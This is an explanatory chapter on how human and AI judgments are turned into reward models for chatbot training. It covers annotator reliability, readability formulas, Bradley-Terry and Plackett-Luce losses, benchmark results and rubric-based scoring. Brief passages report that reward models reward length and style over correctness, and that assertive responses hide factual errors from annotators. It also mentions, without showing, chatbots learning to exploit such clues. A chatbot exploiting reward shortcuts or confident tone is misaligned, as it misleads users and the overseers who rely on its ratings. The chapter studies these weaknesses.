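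The two questions come from GopherCite, an earlier DeepMind system that Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) described in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*. GopherCite answered users' questions with a claim and an exact quotation from a web page. A plausible answer is a reasonable, relevant reply. A supported answer has enough evidence to convince the annotator that all of it is true. An answer can pass either test and fail the other. When someone asked on what day the pubs ran dry in a poem about a rugby match, GopherCite gave a precise date but quoted lines that contained no date, so the answer was plausible but unsupported. When asked why strawberries have their seeds on the outside, it replied that they are the only fruit that does, and quoted a page that said so. This answer was supported but not plausible, because it didn't explain anything.

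Supported answers can also be false. Menick and colleagues tested GopherCite on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out common misconceptions. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, for example, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted the company's slogan as support. Annotators who saw the quotations judged 59.3 percent of GopherCite's answers to be plausible and supported. When annotators judged the same answers without the quotations, using lists of correct and incorrect answers, they rated only 22.2 percent as truthful and informative.

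The annotators' comments suggest that they knew such answers weren't literally true. The guidelines hadn't covered slogans, satire or fiction, so the annotators had to decide for themselves whether a quotation was enough. The format also made it hard to give a true answer, since few web pages include a statement that an energy drink doesn't make people grow wings. A quotation can also mislead if it comes from an unreliable page, or from the one study that found an effect when several others did not.

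The most useful figures on reliability come from *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023), in which people recruited online marked ten kinds of error in chatbot responses. Agreement was lowest for factual errors, at 0.64, and highest for unjustified refusals, at 0.94. Factual errors are harder to spot than refusals because finding them takes research. These figures use Gwet's AC1, which tends to come out higher than alpha when most answers are "no", so they don't show that people agree more about facts than about toxicity.

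### Readability

A response is readable if its intended reader can understand it on a first reading. To check this, an annotator needs to know who that reader is, and can then mark any word or step that would make the reader stop.

Software can do part of the work. The Flesch-Kincaid formula, which dates from a 1975 study for the US Navy, estimates the American school grade a reader needs to have reached:

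$$\text{grade} = 0.39 \times \frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} + 11.8 \times \frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}} - 15.59$$

Longer sentences and longer words both raise the grade. Here are two ways a bank might tell customers about unused accounts:

| Sentence | Words | Syllables | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The bank will close your account if you do not use it for a year." | 15 | 16 | 2.8 |
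| "Accounts exhibiting no activity for twelve consecutive months are subject to termination by the institution." | 15 | 32 | 15.4 |

For the first sentence, the grade is 0.39 × 15 + 11.8 × 16/15 − 15.59, or about 2.8. The second has the same number of words but twice as many syllables, which raises the grade to 15.4, the level of a university student. Most people would agree that the first is easier.

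But the formula only counts syllables, words and sentences. The first sentence would still get 2.8 with its words in reverse order, although nobody could follow it. "The put lets you sell the stock at the strike price" gets 0.5, below first grade, because every word has one syllable, but only a reader who knows something about financial options will understand it. The formula also doesn't measure whether a response puts its steps in a sensible order, explains its terms or leaves the answer until the fourth paragraph.

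It also can't detect a change in meaning. The first bank sentence says that the bank *will* close the account, while the second says only that it might. Replacing "will" with "may" would correct this and leave the grade at 2.8. As in the blender example, someone has to check accuracy separately.

A readability ranking can reverse when the intended reader changes. Ouyang and colleagues published a sample prompt in which the user requests a passage in plain terms that a second grader could understand. A response that suits most adults would fail that request. For a bank's lawyers, however, "consecutive" may be the better word despite its length, because it makes clear that the twelve months must be unbroken. If the guidelines don't name a reader, annotators will probably judge by what they find easy, and they may know much more or much less than the customers.

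There is less evidence on how reliably people judge readability. Hosking and colleagues left ease of understanding off their list of errors because they considered it too subjective. The nearest evidence is the coherence ratings in HelpSteer2, where agreement between annotators stayed low even after filtering.

People do notice large differences in readability. Hosking and colleagues told several chatbots to write either as if to a child or in the technical language of an expert, and a separate group of annotators rated the complexity of the responses from 1 to 5. Both the ratings and the Flesch-Kincaid grades were higher for the expert versions. But more complex responses also tended to get higher scores for overall quality, with a correlation of 0.53. Asking people which response is better may therefore favor text that customers find harder to read, so a team that cares about readability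 should ask about it directly.

### Judging one criterion apart from the others

Annotators may answer even a specific question partly from their general impression of the response. Hosking and colleagues tested this by asking one group to say, yes or no, whether each response contained each kind of error. A different group scored the overall quality of the same responses from 1 to 5, by whatever standards they thought important. The 900 responses came from four chatbots and from human writers, and included news summaries, product descriptions and how-to instructions.

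The team then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the quality score. Refusals lowered it the most. Factual errors and departures from the source material lowered it much less, so a ranking by overall quality is only weak evidence of accuracy. The team couldn't learn much about the effect of harmful content or bad grammar, because they appeared in less than 1 percent of responses.

In another part of the study, annotators saw some responses that the chatbot had written for a different prompt. For example, a how-to guide might appear under a request for a product description. Annotators correctly marked these responses as irrelevant. More than 97 percent of the time, they gave the mismatched response a lower score than the one beside it, which shows that they were paying attention. But they were also more likely to mark it as factually incorrect and self-contradictory, even though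 being under the wrong prompt doesn't make its statements false and the instructions said to judge facts regardless of the request.

Hosking and colleagues suspect that annotators quickly form an opinion of the whole response and then expect a bad response to contain errors. Some annotators may instead have misunderstood the question and marked the response as an incorrect answer to the prompt. That could explain the factual errors but doesn't easily explain the contradictions, because whether a text contradicts itself doesn't depend on the prompt.

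Tone had a larger effect. The researchers gave chatbots hidden instructions to answer either cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or with authority. They also used the instructions for simple and complex language. Online annotators marked the factual errors, and the researchers carefully checked a sample of 300 responses themselves. Leaving out refusals, the percentages of responses with factual errors were:

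| Style of response | Found by online annotators | Found by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1 | 12.5 |
| No special instruction | 4.3 | 20.3 |
| Assertive | 2.2 | 24.6 |
| Simple language | 5.1 | 25.0 |
| Complex language | 4.4 | 18.6 |

The annotators missed most of the errors in every style except the cautious one. Among the first three styles, they judged the assertive responses the most accurate and the cautious ones the least, while the researchers found the opposite. A ranking by factual accuracy from these annotators would therefore have favored the style with the most errors. The researchers' sample had only about 60 responses per style, so their percentages are rough, but the gap for assertive responses is too large to be due to sampling error.

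Part of the problem may have been lack of time. The instructions told annotators to check facts with Wikipedia or Google. They were paid £0.60 for each pair of responses, and median pay was a little over £13 an hour, which suggests that they spent about three minutes checking two responses for a list of possible errors. Some errors may also have been lost because several people judged each response and the researchers kept only the most common answer. If only one of four annotators looks up a date and finds it wrong, the other three outvote them. Majority voting is reasonable for matters of opinion, but for facts it would be better to let one annotator with a source overrule the rest.

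Later studies have found that ratings are also influenced by things annotators weren't asked to consider. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) cites research showing that people prefer responses that agree with them, and that models trained to imitate human ratings favor longer responses. The paper then looks for similar effects in PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023 in which 1,396 people said how much they cared about seven qualities, such as safety or being "factual and informative". These people then chatted with up to four models at a time and rated the responses from 1 to 100. The analysis covers 29,347 responses from 21 models.

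Chen and colleagues measured seven features of the text as proxies for the seven qualities. For "factual and informative", they counted numbers and capitalized words. They also measured five features the survey hadn't mentioned, including length, lists and headings, and language typical of refusals. Then they compared responses to the same prompt, adjusting for which model wrote each one and where it appeared on the screen.

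Length had the strongest link with ratings. A response that was longer by one standard deviation got about 5.6 more points. Relevance to the prompt was associated with 3.7 more points, lists and headings with 1.9 more, and refusal language with 2.1 fewer. Words of caution, the stand-in for safety, made almost no difference. The five unmentioned features explained at least as much of the variation in ratings as the seven stand-ins did, but both sets together left most of it unexplained.

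People considered longer responses more factual and informative, while the count of numbers and capitalized words had almost no connection with that opinion. The survey item combined two qualities, and a longer response can easily be more informative without being more accurate, so this result doesn't establish that people mistake length for accuracy. Chen and colleagues didn't check whether the responses were correct, and nobody varied the length experimentally, so length may have accompanied the higher ratings without causing them.

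Chen and colleagues also warn that the mismatch between what people say they want and what they reward depends partly on how one measures it. When they measured qualities by the text features, people who said a quality was important to them gave it hardly any extra weight. When they instead used other participants' perceptions of each model, people who cared more about a quality did give higher ratings to the models that were strong on it. Some of the apparent inconsistency therefore came from crude measures.

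Participants who had asked for shorter answers in their other conversations gave length less weight in their ratings. Their relative priorities among the seven qualities didn't predict how much weight they gave length.

### What helps

Some direct evidence supports asking narrow questions. The Sparrow team compared specific and general rules on the same dialogues and got better agreement using the specific ones. Narrow questions help most when people disagree about what a word like "harmful" means, and less when the answer requires research. For example, Hosking and colleagues' question about factual errors was already narrow, but annotators still missed most of the errors.

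Giving annotators sources reduces the research they have to do. A short quotation is quicker to check than a whole web page, and the annotator doesn't have to find it. It isn't clear how much this improved the judgments in the DeepMind projects. Sparrow was more accurate than its predecessor partly because it could use search results when writing its answers, not only because its annotators could see them. Guidelines should also say what to do when a source is unreliable, joking or out of date. Otherwise, annotators may approve a false claim because a source supports it, such as the claim that an energy drink gives people wings.

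Menick and colleagues kept only annotators who agreed with the researchers' preferences on at least 85 percent of a test set, and all the training data came from this group. This is sensible for judging facts if the researchers are right, but for toxicity it can exclude people whose different reactions are legitimate, including members of the groups that the chatbot might offend. Wang, He and colleagues argue in *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) that much disagreement reflects real differences in values and in how people interpret a rubric, and note that it persists in Nvidia's HelpSteer3-Preference data even after careful filtering. Screening also doesn't guarantee better agreement, as the results for InstructGPT's annotators showed.

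Attention checks aren't enough to show that an annotator can spot factual errors. Annotators in Hosking and colleagues' study nearly always noticed a response to the wrong prompt, but people recruited in much the same way missed factual errors stated confidently. A better test for an accuracy project would include fluent, assertive responses with known mistakes and measure how many of the mistakes each annotator finds.

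Asking about one criterion at a time is probably worthwhile, though the evidence is indirect. Hosking and colleagues told annotators to judge each kind of error separately where possible, but responses paired with the wrong prompts still got lower marks for accuracy. They also found that people who had just gone through the list of errors gave overall scores that followed those errors more closely than other people's scores did. Using different people for different criteria avoids this carryover, but someone judging only accuracy can still be impressed by a confident tone. A team can check for the influence of general impressions by pairing a few responses with the wrong prompts and seeing whether its accuracy group scores them lower, which would mean the annotators are still judging more than the facts.

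## Turning rankings into a score

Developers train a reward model by splitting each ranking into preference pairs and adjusting the model until it tends to score the preferred response in each pair higher.

### From a ranking to pairs

In the blender example, the readability ranking put C first (the warm reply with the wrong refund limit), then A, then D, then the legalistic B. That ranking gives six pairs, but the accuracy ranking gives three because A, B and D tied.

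Developers usually leave ties out of the training, so nothing in the accuracy data trains the reward model to give A, B and D the same score. The model could score the polite A far above the insulting D for accuracy, and no pair from this ranking would correct it.

InstructGPT's training set had about 33,000 prompts with four to nine ranked responses each, so splitting the rankings produces between about 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs before removing ties.

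### The Bradley-Terry model

A pair records only which response won, so training needs a rule that connects scores with choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry presented in 1952. It gives the probability that a person prefers response $y_1$ to response $y_2$, both written for prompt $x$, as

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

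Here $r$ is the score, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any difference in score into a number between 0 and 1. Two responses with equal scores each have a 50 percent chance of winning. A lead of 1 raises the chance to 73 percent, a lead of 2 to 88 percent and a lead of 3 to 95 percent. Chess ratings use the same formula in different units, and a lead of 1 here equals about 174 Elo points.

A chatbot rarely writes the same long response twice, so developers can't keep a rating for each response the way a chess federation does for players who return for many games. They need a model that works out the score from the text. They start with a language model, which already captures a good deal of what a passage means. Its last layer normally produces one number for every token in the vocabulary to predict the next token. Developers replace this layer with a small one that produces a single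 number, and they use its value at the end of the response as the score.

Ouyang and colleagues built InstructGPT's reward model this way from a 6-billion-parameter version of GPT-3. They used it even to train the 175-billion-parameter chatbot, because a small reward model saved computing power and training a 175-billion-parameter one could be unstable. For HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues started from Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3.

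### Scoring the blender responses

For one prompt with no ties, the reward model's loss is

$$L = -\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}} \sum_{(w,l)} \log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

where $y_w$ is the preferred response in a pair, $y_l$ is the other one, and the sum runs over all $\binom{K}{2}$ pairs. Each term is small when the reward model gave a high probability to the choice that the annotator actually made. Suppose a half-trained reward model for readability scores C at 2.0, A at 1.0, D at 0.5 and B at −1.0:

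| Pair | Difference in score | Predicted probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| C over A | 1.0 | 73.1% | 0.313 |
| C over D | 1.5 | 81.8% | 0.201 |
| C over B | 3.0 | 95.3% | 0.049 |
| A over D | 0.5 | 62.2% | 0.474 |
| A over B | 2.0 | 88.1% | 0.127 |
| D over B | 1.5 | 81.8% | 0.201 |

The six terms average about 0.228. If the model reversed the top two, scoring A at 2.0 and C at 1.0, the loss for C over A would rise to 1.313 and the average to 0.394. Swapping the scores of C and B, the best and worst responses, would instead raise the average to 1.728. A model that had learned nothing about the ranking and gave all four responses the same score would average 0.693.

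Training changes the model's parameters a little at a time to lower this average over all the prompts. The more probability the model gave to the wrong outcome for a pair, the more training on that pair moves its two scores apart. With the scores in the table, the probability of the wrong outcome is 0.27 for C over A and only 0.05 for C over B, which the model already has nearly right. After the swap of C and A, it would be 0.73 for C over A.

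The formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding 10 to all four scores would leave every probability and the loss unchanged, so a score of 2.0 means nothing by itself. Ouyang and colleagues therefore shifted the scores before reinforcement learning so that their contractors' example responses averaged zero. Adding 5 to the score of every answer about refunds and subtracting 5 from the score of every poem would also leave the loss unchanged, because annotators only compare responses to the same prompt. So a refund answer with a score of 2 is not necessarily better than a poem with a score of 1.

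Ouyang and colleagues at first shuffled all the pairs together and treated each as a separate training example. After a single pass through the data, the reward model had overfitted, meaning that it fitted its training pairs too closely and did worse on new ones. With nine responses to a prompt, each response appears in eight pairs, so the model had trained on it eight times by the end of that pass. They fixed this by keeping all the pairs from one prompt together in a single training step. This improved accuracy on new pairs and took much less computation, because the model could score each of the nine responses once and reuse the scores for all 36 pairs. Dividing by the number of pairs keeps a prompt with nine responses from counting six times as much as one with four.

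The plain loss does not account for how much better the preferred response was. Wang and colleagues had collected ratings of this, so they used a scaled version that multiplies each pair's loss by the strength of the preference. A pair rated "much better" then counts three times as much as one rated "slightly better".

### Using the whole ranking at once

The six pairs from one ranking aren't independent. If C beats A and A beats D, then C must beat D, because all three results come from the same list. The Plackett-Luce model avoids the problem by giving a probability to the whole list. It treats a ranking as a series of choices, in which the annotator picks the best response, then the best of those left, and so on. With the scores above, the probability of the order C, A, D, B is

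$$\frac{e^{2}}{e^{2}+e^{1}+e^{0.5}+e^{-1}} \times \frac{e^{1}}{e^{1}+e^{0.5}+e^{-1}} \times \frac{e^{0.5}}{e^{0.5}+e^{-1}} \approx 0.61 \times 0.57 \times 0.82 \approx 0.29$$

Four responses can be ranked in 24 orders, so a random guess would give each order a probability of about 0.04. Training can use the negative logarithm of the human ranking's probability as its loss. With only two responses, the formula is the same as Bradley-Terry.

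Plackett-Luce fits full rankings more naturally, but it assumes that annotators rank from the top down, so it doesn't describe someone who starts by ruling out the worst response. Its basic form also doesn't allow ties, so the accuracy ranking would need special treatment. When annotators see only two responses, as they do for HelpSteer3-Preference, the choice between the two models makes no difference.

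### When people don't share one scale

Bradley-Terry makes the strong assumption that a single scale describes everyone's choices and that the choices are consistent along it. For example, if the odds are 2.7 to 1 that C beats A and 1.6 to 1 that A beats D, the formula requires odds of about 4.5 to 1 that C beats D.

A group can break this rule even if each member is consistent. Suppose one annotator ranks three responses C, A, D, another ranks them A, D, C, and a third ranks them D, C, A. Two of the three prefer C to A, two prefer A to D, and two prefer D to C. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle. The best-fitting Bradley-Terry model gives all three responses the same score and predicts an even split for every pair.

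Ordinary disagreement is easier to handle. If three quarters of annotators prefer C to A, the loss is lowest when C's score is $\ln 3$, or about 1.1, higher than A's. If every annotator preferred C, no gap would be best, because the loss would keep falling as the gap grew. But a gap of 1.1 could mean that most people find C slightly better, or that a majority mildly prefers it and a quarter strongly dislikes it.

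This second case may be common. In *Diffusion Reward Models*, Wang and colleagues examined MultiPref, a dataset in which several people judged each pair of responses. When they judged overall preference, at least one person favored each response in 45.6 percent of pairs. They agreed more about harmlessness, with unanimous judgments on 87 percent of pairs. The paper also cites a theoretical result that Bradley-Terry training on a mixed group works like a Borda count, a voting rule that gives a candidate one point for every rival a voter ranks below it. How strongly people feel therefore doesn't affect the score. If 60 percent of annotators find a joke slightly better than a plain answer and 40 percent find it deeply insulting, the joke gets the higher score.

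Ouyang and colleagues recognized this danger and suggested giving more weight to the members of a minority group when a text affects that group in particular. They couldn't tell from their own data where contractors disagreed, though, because they had only one person judge most comparisons to save money.

The diffusion approach draws 32 possible scores for each response. A developer can average them or use their spread to spot responses that people would disagree about. Skipping the 30 percent of pairs with the least certain predictions raised its accuracy on one helpfulness test from 80.8 to 88.1 percent. It detects disagreement only roughly. Its scores fell into separate clusters for 63 percent of the responses that had received both high and low helpfulness ratings from people, but also for 38 percent of those that people had rated almost alike.

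### How well reward models predict choices

Ouyang and colleagues tested whether reward models could predict the preferences of people whose rankings they had not been trained on. They divided InstructGPT's contractors into five groups and trained on the rankings of four groups at a time. The models predicted the choices of contractors in the training groups 72.4 percent of the time, and those of contractors in the group left out 69.6 percent of the time. Most of what the models had learned therefore carried over to new people, at least to people OpenAI had hired and instructed in the same way.

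Both figures are better than they may look, because the annotators agreed with one another only 72.6 percent of the time, which limits how well any scorer can do. Ignoring ties, even a scorer that always picked the majority's favorite would match a single annotator between 73 and 84 percent of the time. It would be about 73 percent if people split evenly on some pairs and agreed completely on the rest, and about 84 percent if they disagreed equally often on every pair.

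Later results mostly come from benchmarks with fixed right answers. RM-Bench covers chat, safety, mathematics and code. For chat, it uses good responses from GPT-4o and versions with inserted errors, sometimes differing by a single word. It also includes longer and more heavily formatted versions to detect reward models that favor style over substance. JudgeBench pairs correct and incorrect responses to difficult questions about knowledge, logic, mathematics and coding.

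In 2025 Wang and colleagues used HelpSteer3-Preference to train reward models that beat the best scores in the RM-Bench and JudgeBench papers. A model trained only on the data in languages other than English scored 82.4 percent on RM-Bench, compared with 70.1 in the benchmark's paper. Another, trained only on the English data, scored 73.7 percent on JudgeBench, compared with 64.3. Training on all the data gave lower scores, 78.5 percent on RM-Bench and 68.9 on JudgeBench.

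Length explains much of the difference. When both responses were short, each model picked the correct one about 85 percent of the time. When the incorrect response was longer, the English model's accuracy fell to 59.8 percent, while the multilingual model's fell only to 78.3 percent.

Scores have risen considerably since then. The best results in the following table come from Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Skill-RM*, which describes a judge that can consult rubrics and tools:

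| System | How it judges | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3, English | one score | not given | 79.9 | 73.7 |
| HelpSteer3, multilingual | one score | not given | 82.4 | 69.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (8 billion parameters) | one score | 84.1 | 92.8 | 80.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | general model, prompted | 81.1 | 89.8 | 80.8 |
| Skill-RM with Qwen3.5-27B | rubrics and tools | 85.0 | 91.5 | 82.1 |
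| Skill-RM with extra material for each question | rubrics and tools | 86.0 | 91.5 | 89.7 |
| OpenRS with Qwen3.5-27B | rubrics for each question | 84.0 | 87.5 | 93.1 |

A fairly small reward model with a single score is the best of these on RM-Bench, while the systems with rubrics do better on JudgeBench. The systems in the last two rows had extra evidence for each question, so comparing them with the others isn't fair. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) points out that the methods aren't strictly comparable on RM-Bench, because some judges see both responses side by side while a scalar reward model scores each one alone.

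These figures also don't measure how well a reward model predicts what people like. *UXBench Pro* (2026) notes that such benchmarks mainly test correctness or usefulness for training rather than the preferences of different users. It cites an earlier finding that accuracy on pairs correlates only weakly with the quality of the chatbots later trained with the reward model. In Nvidia's results, for example, the English reward model scored lower than the multilingual one on RM-Bench, but the chatbot trained on the English model's scores got 87.0 on Arena Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts graded by an AI, compared with 69.8 for the other chatbot.

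A reward model can also predict choices correctly for poor reasons. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) trained the same small reward model on 25 random parts of a dataset and compared its predictions for each pair with and without that pair in the training data. The models mostly memorized easy pairs, where people had strongly preferred one response, although memorizing would be most useful for hard, unusual cases. On new pairs, they relied heavily on simple clues such as length and whether the response complied with the request. In one of the two datasets they used, which had responses from 21 chatbots, the most important clue was which chatbot had written the response.

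The training formula used the scores people gave in that dataset, which may have exaggerated the attention to easy pairs. The same pattern appeared in the other dataset, where the formula did not use scores. A later section covers what happens when a chatbot learns to exploit such clues.

### Comparisons from an AI annotator

Developers can also have another model compare the responses. UltraFeedback, a dataset from October 2023, used GPT-4 instead of human annotators. Wang and colleagues accept that this improved on the careless human labels in some early datasets, but they argue that a dataset can't be more reliable than its annotator, and GPT-4 scored 86.0 percent on the original RewardBench, well behind the best reward models trained with human data. They add that GPT-4 tends to prefer its own responses and those of models trained to write like it, and that OpenAI's terms of use can limit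 what a company does with the labels.

The 86 percent figure is weaker evidence than it seems. Elsewhere in the same paper, Wang and colleagues call RewardBench no longer relevant, partly because quirks of formatting can give the answer away. It has also become dated, since much stronger judges are now available. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, measured how often various scorers agreed with the human choices in HelpSteer3 and with LitBench, which has readers' votes on pairs of stories:

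| Scorer | Type | HelpSteer3 | LitBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | general model, prompted | 83.2% | 72.0% |
| GPT-5 | general model, prompted | 82.5% | 76.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | general model, prompted | 82.1% | 71.8% |
| INF-ORM (70 billion parameters) | reward model, one score | 80.8% | 71.4% |
| Skywork-Reward v0.2 (8 billion parameters) | reward model, one score | 79.5% | 65.9% |

Without special training for the task, general models from 2025 matched people slightly more often than these reward models did. The HelpSteer3 labels are easier to match than a single person's opinion, because Nvidia had already removed the samples its annotators disagreed on most. Even so, it is hard to argue that AI labels are generally less accurate than a reward model's judgments.

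AI judges also agree with one another about as often as people do. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) had OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 score four pieces of writing for each of 200 prompts, using the same rubric. Both gave the same piece the higher score in 77.9 percent of pairs, excluding pairs that either judge had tied. But two models can agree because they share a mistake or a preference that people don't have.

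Wang and colleagues' argument for specialists is more persuasive. Judging a physics derivation or a Korean idiom takes knowledge that ordinary annotators lack, and Wang and colleagues knew of no evidence that a model acting as a specialist could match a real one. They also point out that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI still hire specialists to annotate data, even though these companies have the strongest models.

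Their experiments give this some support. A reward model trained on the general part of the dataset scored 77.1 on RM-Bench and 69.7 on JudgeBench. Adding the science and code samples, which specialists had judged, raised the scores to 79.9 and 73.7. But it also increased the amount of data by about three quarters, so the gain may not have come from the specialists' expertise.

The code samples show that specialists' labels help only if they measure what the developer needs. A reward model trained on those samples alone scored 54.8 percent on JudgeBench's coding questions, little better than guessing. The software engineers were asked to consider comments and coding style as well as correctness, but the benchmark tests only whether the code works. Their labels might still be better for a company that wants readable code.

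Developers can sometimes label responses without a judge. In *Instructions are all you need* (2025), Ren, He and colleagues asked a model to answer a request once with a particular requirement, such as a certain style, and once without it. They assumed that the first response met the requirement and the second did not. Their labels agreed closely with human annotation (rank correlation 0.94). The method costs little, but it works only for qualities that the model can already produce on request.

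### Judges that write a critique first

A reward model that outputs only a single score doesn't explain it. A generative reward model keeps the language model's normal output layer, so it can write a critique of the responses before scoring them or picking the better one. Writing the critique lets it work through a calculation or check whether a response followed an instruction. Developers can also run the model several times and average the scores.

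Wang and colleagues trained both generative and single-score models on the HelpSteer3-Preference data, which allows a fairly direct comparison. The best generative models reached 84.2 percent on RM-Bench and 75.1 percent on JudgeBench, compared with 82.4 and 73.7 percent for the best single-score models. Averaging 32 attempts raised the generative results to 85.5 and 78.6 percent. Part of the gain may come from the starting model, because the generative method didn't work with the Llama model they had used before, and they switched to a related one that already reasoned before answering.

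The improvement requires much more computing. Writing a critique takes over 100 times as much as producing one score, so 32 attempts take over 3,200 times as much. Wang and colleagues consider this much less practical for reinforcement learning, where the chatbot produces a steady stream of responses to score, but useful for smaller evaluations. To reduce the computing needed, *Judging in Latent Space* (2026) replaces the written critique with a compressed internal version. Its judge averaged 69.0 percent over eight tests, compared with 68.1 percent for a matching judge that wrote critiques.

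The order of the responses can also affect judges that read both together. *LegalRewardBench* (2026), a test on legal questions, therefore runs generative judges twice on each pair, once in each order. *Judging the Justification* (2026) does the same and counts how often a judge is right both times. On JudgeBench, two judges with 8 billion parameters were right both times for only 39.1 and 48.3 percent of pairs, while guessing at random each time would give 25 percent. Training that also covered the judges' stated reasons raised the figures to 42.6 and 52.0 percent. A single-score reward model doesn't have this problem, because it scores each response separately.

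Training makes a large difference to small judges. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), a small judge matched a stronger judge's choices between stories 60.0 percent of the time before training. Imitating a larger model's written reasoning raised this to 64.7 percent, and reinforcement learning with a reward for correct verdicts raised it to 83.2 percent. The stronger judge was an imperfect model to copy, because it matched readers' votes 79 percent of the time.

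Rewarding only the verdict has a weakness, because a judge choosing between two responses can often guess right. The *Natural Language Human Feedback* project compared the judges' critiques with the short explanations HelpSteer3's annotators wrote. When Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the right response, its critique still missed the annotators' main point 26 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Some of these critiques may have been reasonable, since a response can be worse for more than one reason. But in one of the paper's examples, a judge called two accounts of the French Revolution factually correct and picked the better one for its structure, while the human critique said the worse one contained errors.

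Wang and colleagues then gave their judge an extra reward for making the same main points as the annotators. A 7-billion-parameter judge's agreement with the human choices in HelpSteer3 rose from 71.3 to 73.8 percent. A 32-billion-parameter version reached 83.2 percent, the same as o3. So annotators' one- or two-sentence explanations of their choices can also be useful training data.

*A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* describes another way to get more from each comparison. Its judge scores both responses for helpfulness and picks the better one. It earns 4 points for the right choice and loses more points the further its scores are from the target scores. In 78 percent of cases, all of the judge's attempts at a pair chose the same response, so rewarding only the choice would have given every attempt the same reward and the judge nothing to learn from. The deductions for inaccurate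 scores still separated better attempts from worse ones.

### Scoring by a rubric

Rubrics replace the general question of which response is better with a list of requirements. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used a separate rubric for each prompt and had a language model check the response against every item. The score is the share of the total weight that the response earns:

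$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

where $w_j$ is the weight of item $j$, and $c_j$ is 1 if the response meets it and 0 if not. They gave essential items a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. With those weights, a rubric for the blender prompt might look like this:

| Requirement | Weight | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirms the refund | 1.0 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
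| Gives the 30-day limit | 1.0 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Is polite | 0.7 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Uses plain words | 0.3 | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Score | | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.77 |

A score of 0.67 can be interpreted on its own, unlike a Bradley-Terry score, and anyone can see that C lost its points on the refund limit. The order of the responses still depends on the weights, and choosing them is part of the problem of combining criteria.

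Gunjal and colleagues, at Scale AI, tested this on medical and scientific questions, using a 7-billion-parameter model and rubrics of 7 to 20 items. They compared several ways of producing the reward, then scored the trained models on 1,000 medical conversations against rubrics that doctors had written:

| Source of the reward | Score |
|---|---|
| AI judge gives a mark from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| AI judge gives a mark after seeing a reference answer | 31.7% |
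| Rubrics written by AI without reference answers | 32.0% |
| Rubrics written by people | 34.8% |
| Rubrics written by AI from reference answers | 35.9% |

AI-written rubrics did as well as human-written ones when people gave the AI a good answer to work from, and clearly worse when they didn't. In a larger set of experiments, one generic rubric for all prompts, with items such as "response is concise", also did worse than rubrics written for each prompt. Letting the judge read the whole rubric and give a single mark worked better than adding up fixed weights.

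The test itself used rubrics, which favors models trained on them, but those models also improved on multiple-choice science questions. Gunjal and colleagues argue that reward models trained on preferences need many comparisons and tend to pick up superficial features such as length. Those criticisms are fair, but the paper's main comparison didn't include such a reward model. It shows that a rubric is better than asking an AI judge for a mark out of ten, but not whether it is better than a few thousand good human rankings.

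*Skill-RM* compares models more directly on one kind of task, ranking responses by how well they followed explicit instructions. The Skywork reward model that leads on RM-Bench had an average rank correlation of only 0.13 with the correct order. Qwen3.5-27B reached 0.41 without help and 0.52 with rubrics, checklists and tools that Chen and colleagues prepared. A single score evidently captures little about whether a response kept to a word limit or used the required format.

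The judge's results also depend on how it gets this material. When Chen and colleagues pasted their general rubrics and other resources directly into the prompt, Qwen's average on the three benchmarks in the earlier table fell from 83.9 to 81.0. The average rose to 86.2 when the judge followed a procedure for selecting only what it needed, but this takes more computing than producing a single score.

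A poor rubric can be worse than none. In *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter judge averaged 56.5 percent on RewardBench 2 without a rubric and 51.3 percent with rubrics it wrote itself. Its accuracy on factual questions fell from 50.9 to 45.3 percent. If a rubric omits the one fact that matters or contains an error, a judge that follows it carefully will make the same mistake every time.

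Developers can combine rubrics with other rewards. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of the field, describes work that got better results by using both automatic checks for problems with definite answers and rubrics for open-ended questions than by using either alone. But a rubric for a story may miss most of what readers enjoy. Wang and colleagues make this point about HelpSteer3-Preference and name creativity, pace and plot as qualities that are hard to verify. An annotator can prefer one story to another without being able to state a rule for the choice, and a ranking still records the preference.

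## Combining several criteria

A chatbot trained only on the readability scores in the blender example would learn to write like response C, which is warm and clear but wrong about the refund limit. Training only on the accuracy scores would not favor the polite response A over the insulting response D. Developers therefore usually combine several criteria, and the way they combine them determines which faults a response's strengths can offset.

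### When criteria conflict

Some criteria conflict. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues collected two sets of comparisons at Anthropic. In one, people asked for help and chose the more helpful response. In the other, they tried to provoke bad behavior and chose the more harmful response. The team then trained scoring models on different mixtures of the two sets, keeping the total at about 42,000 comparisons.

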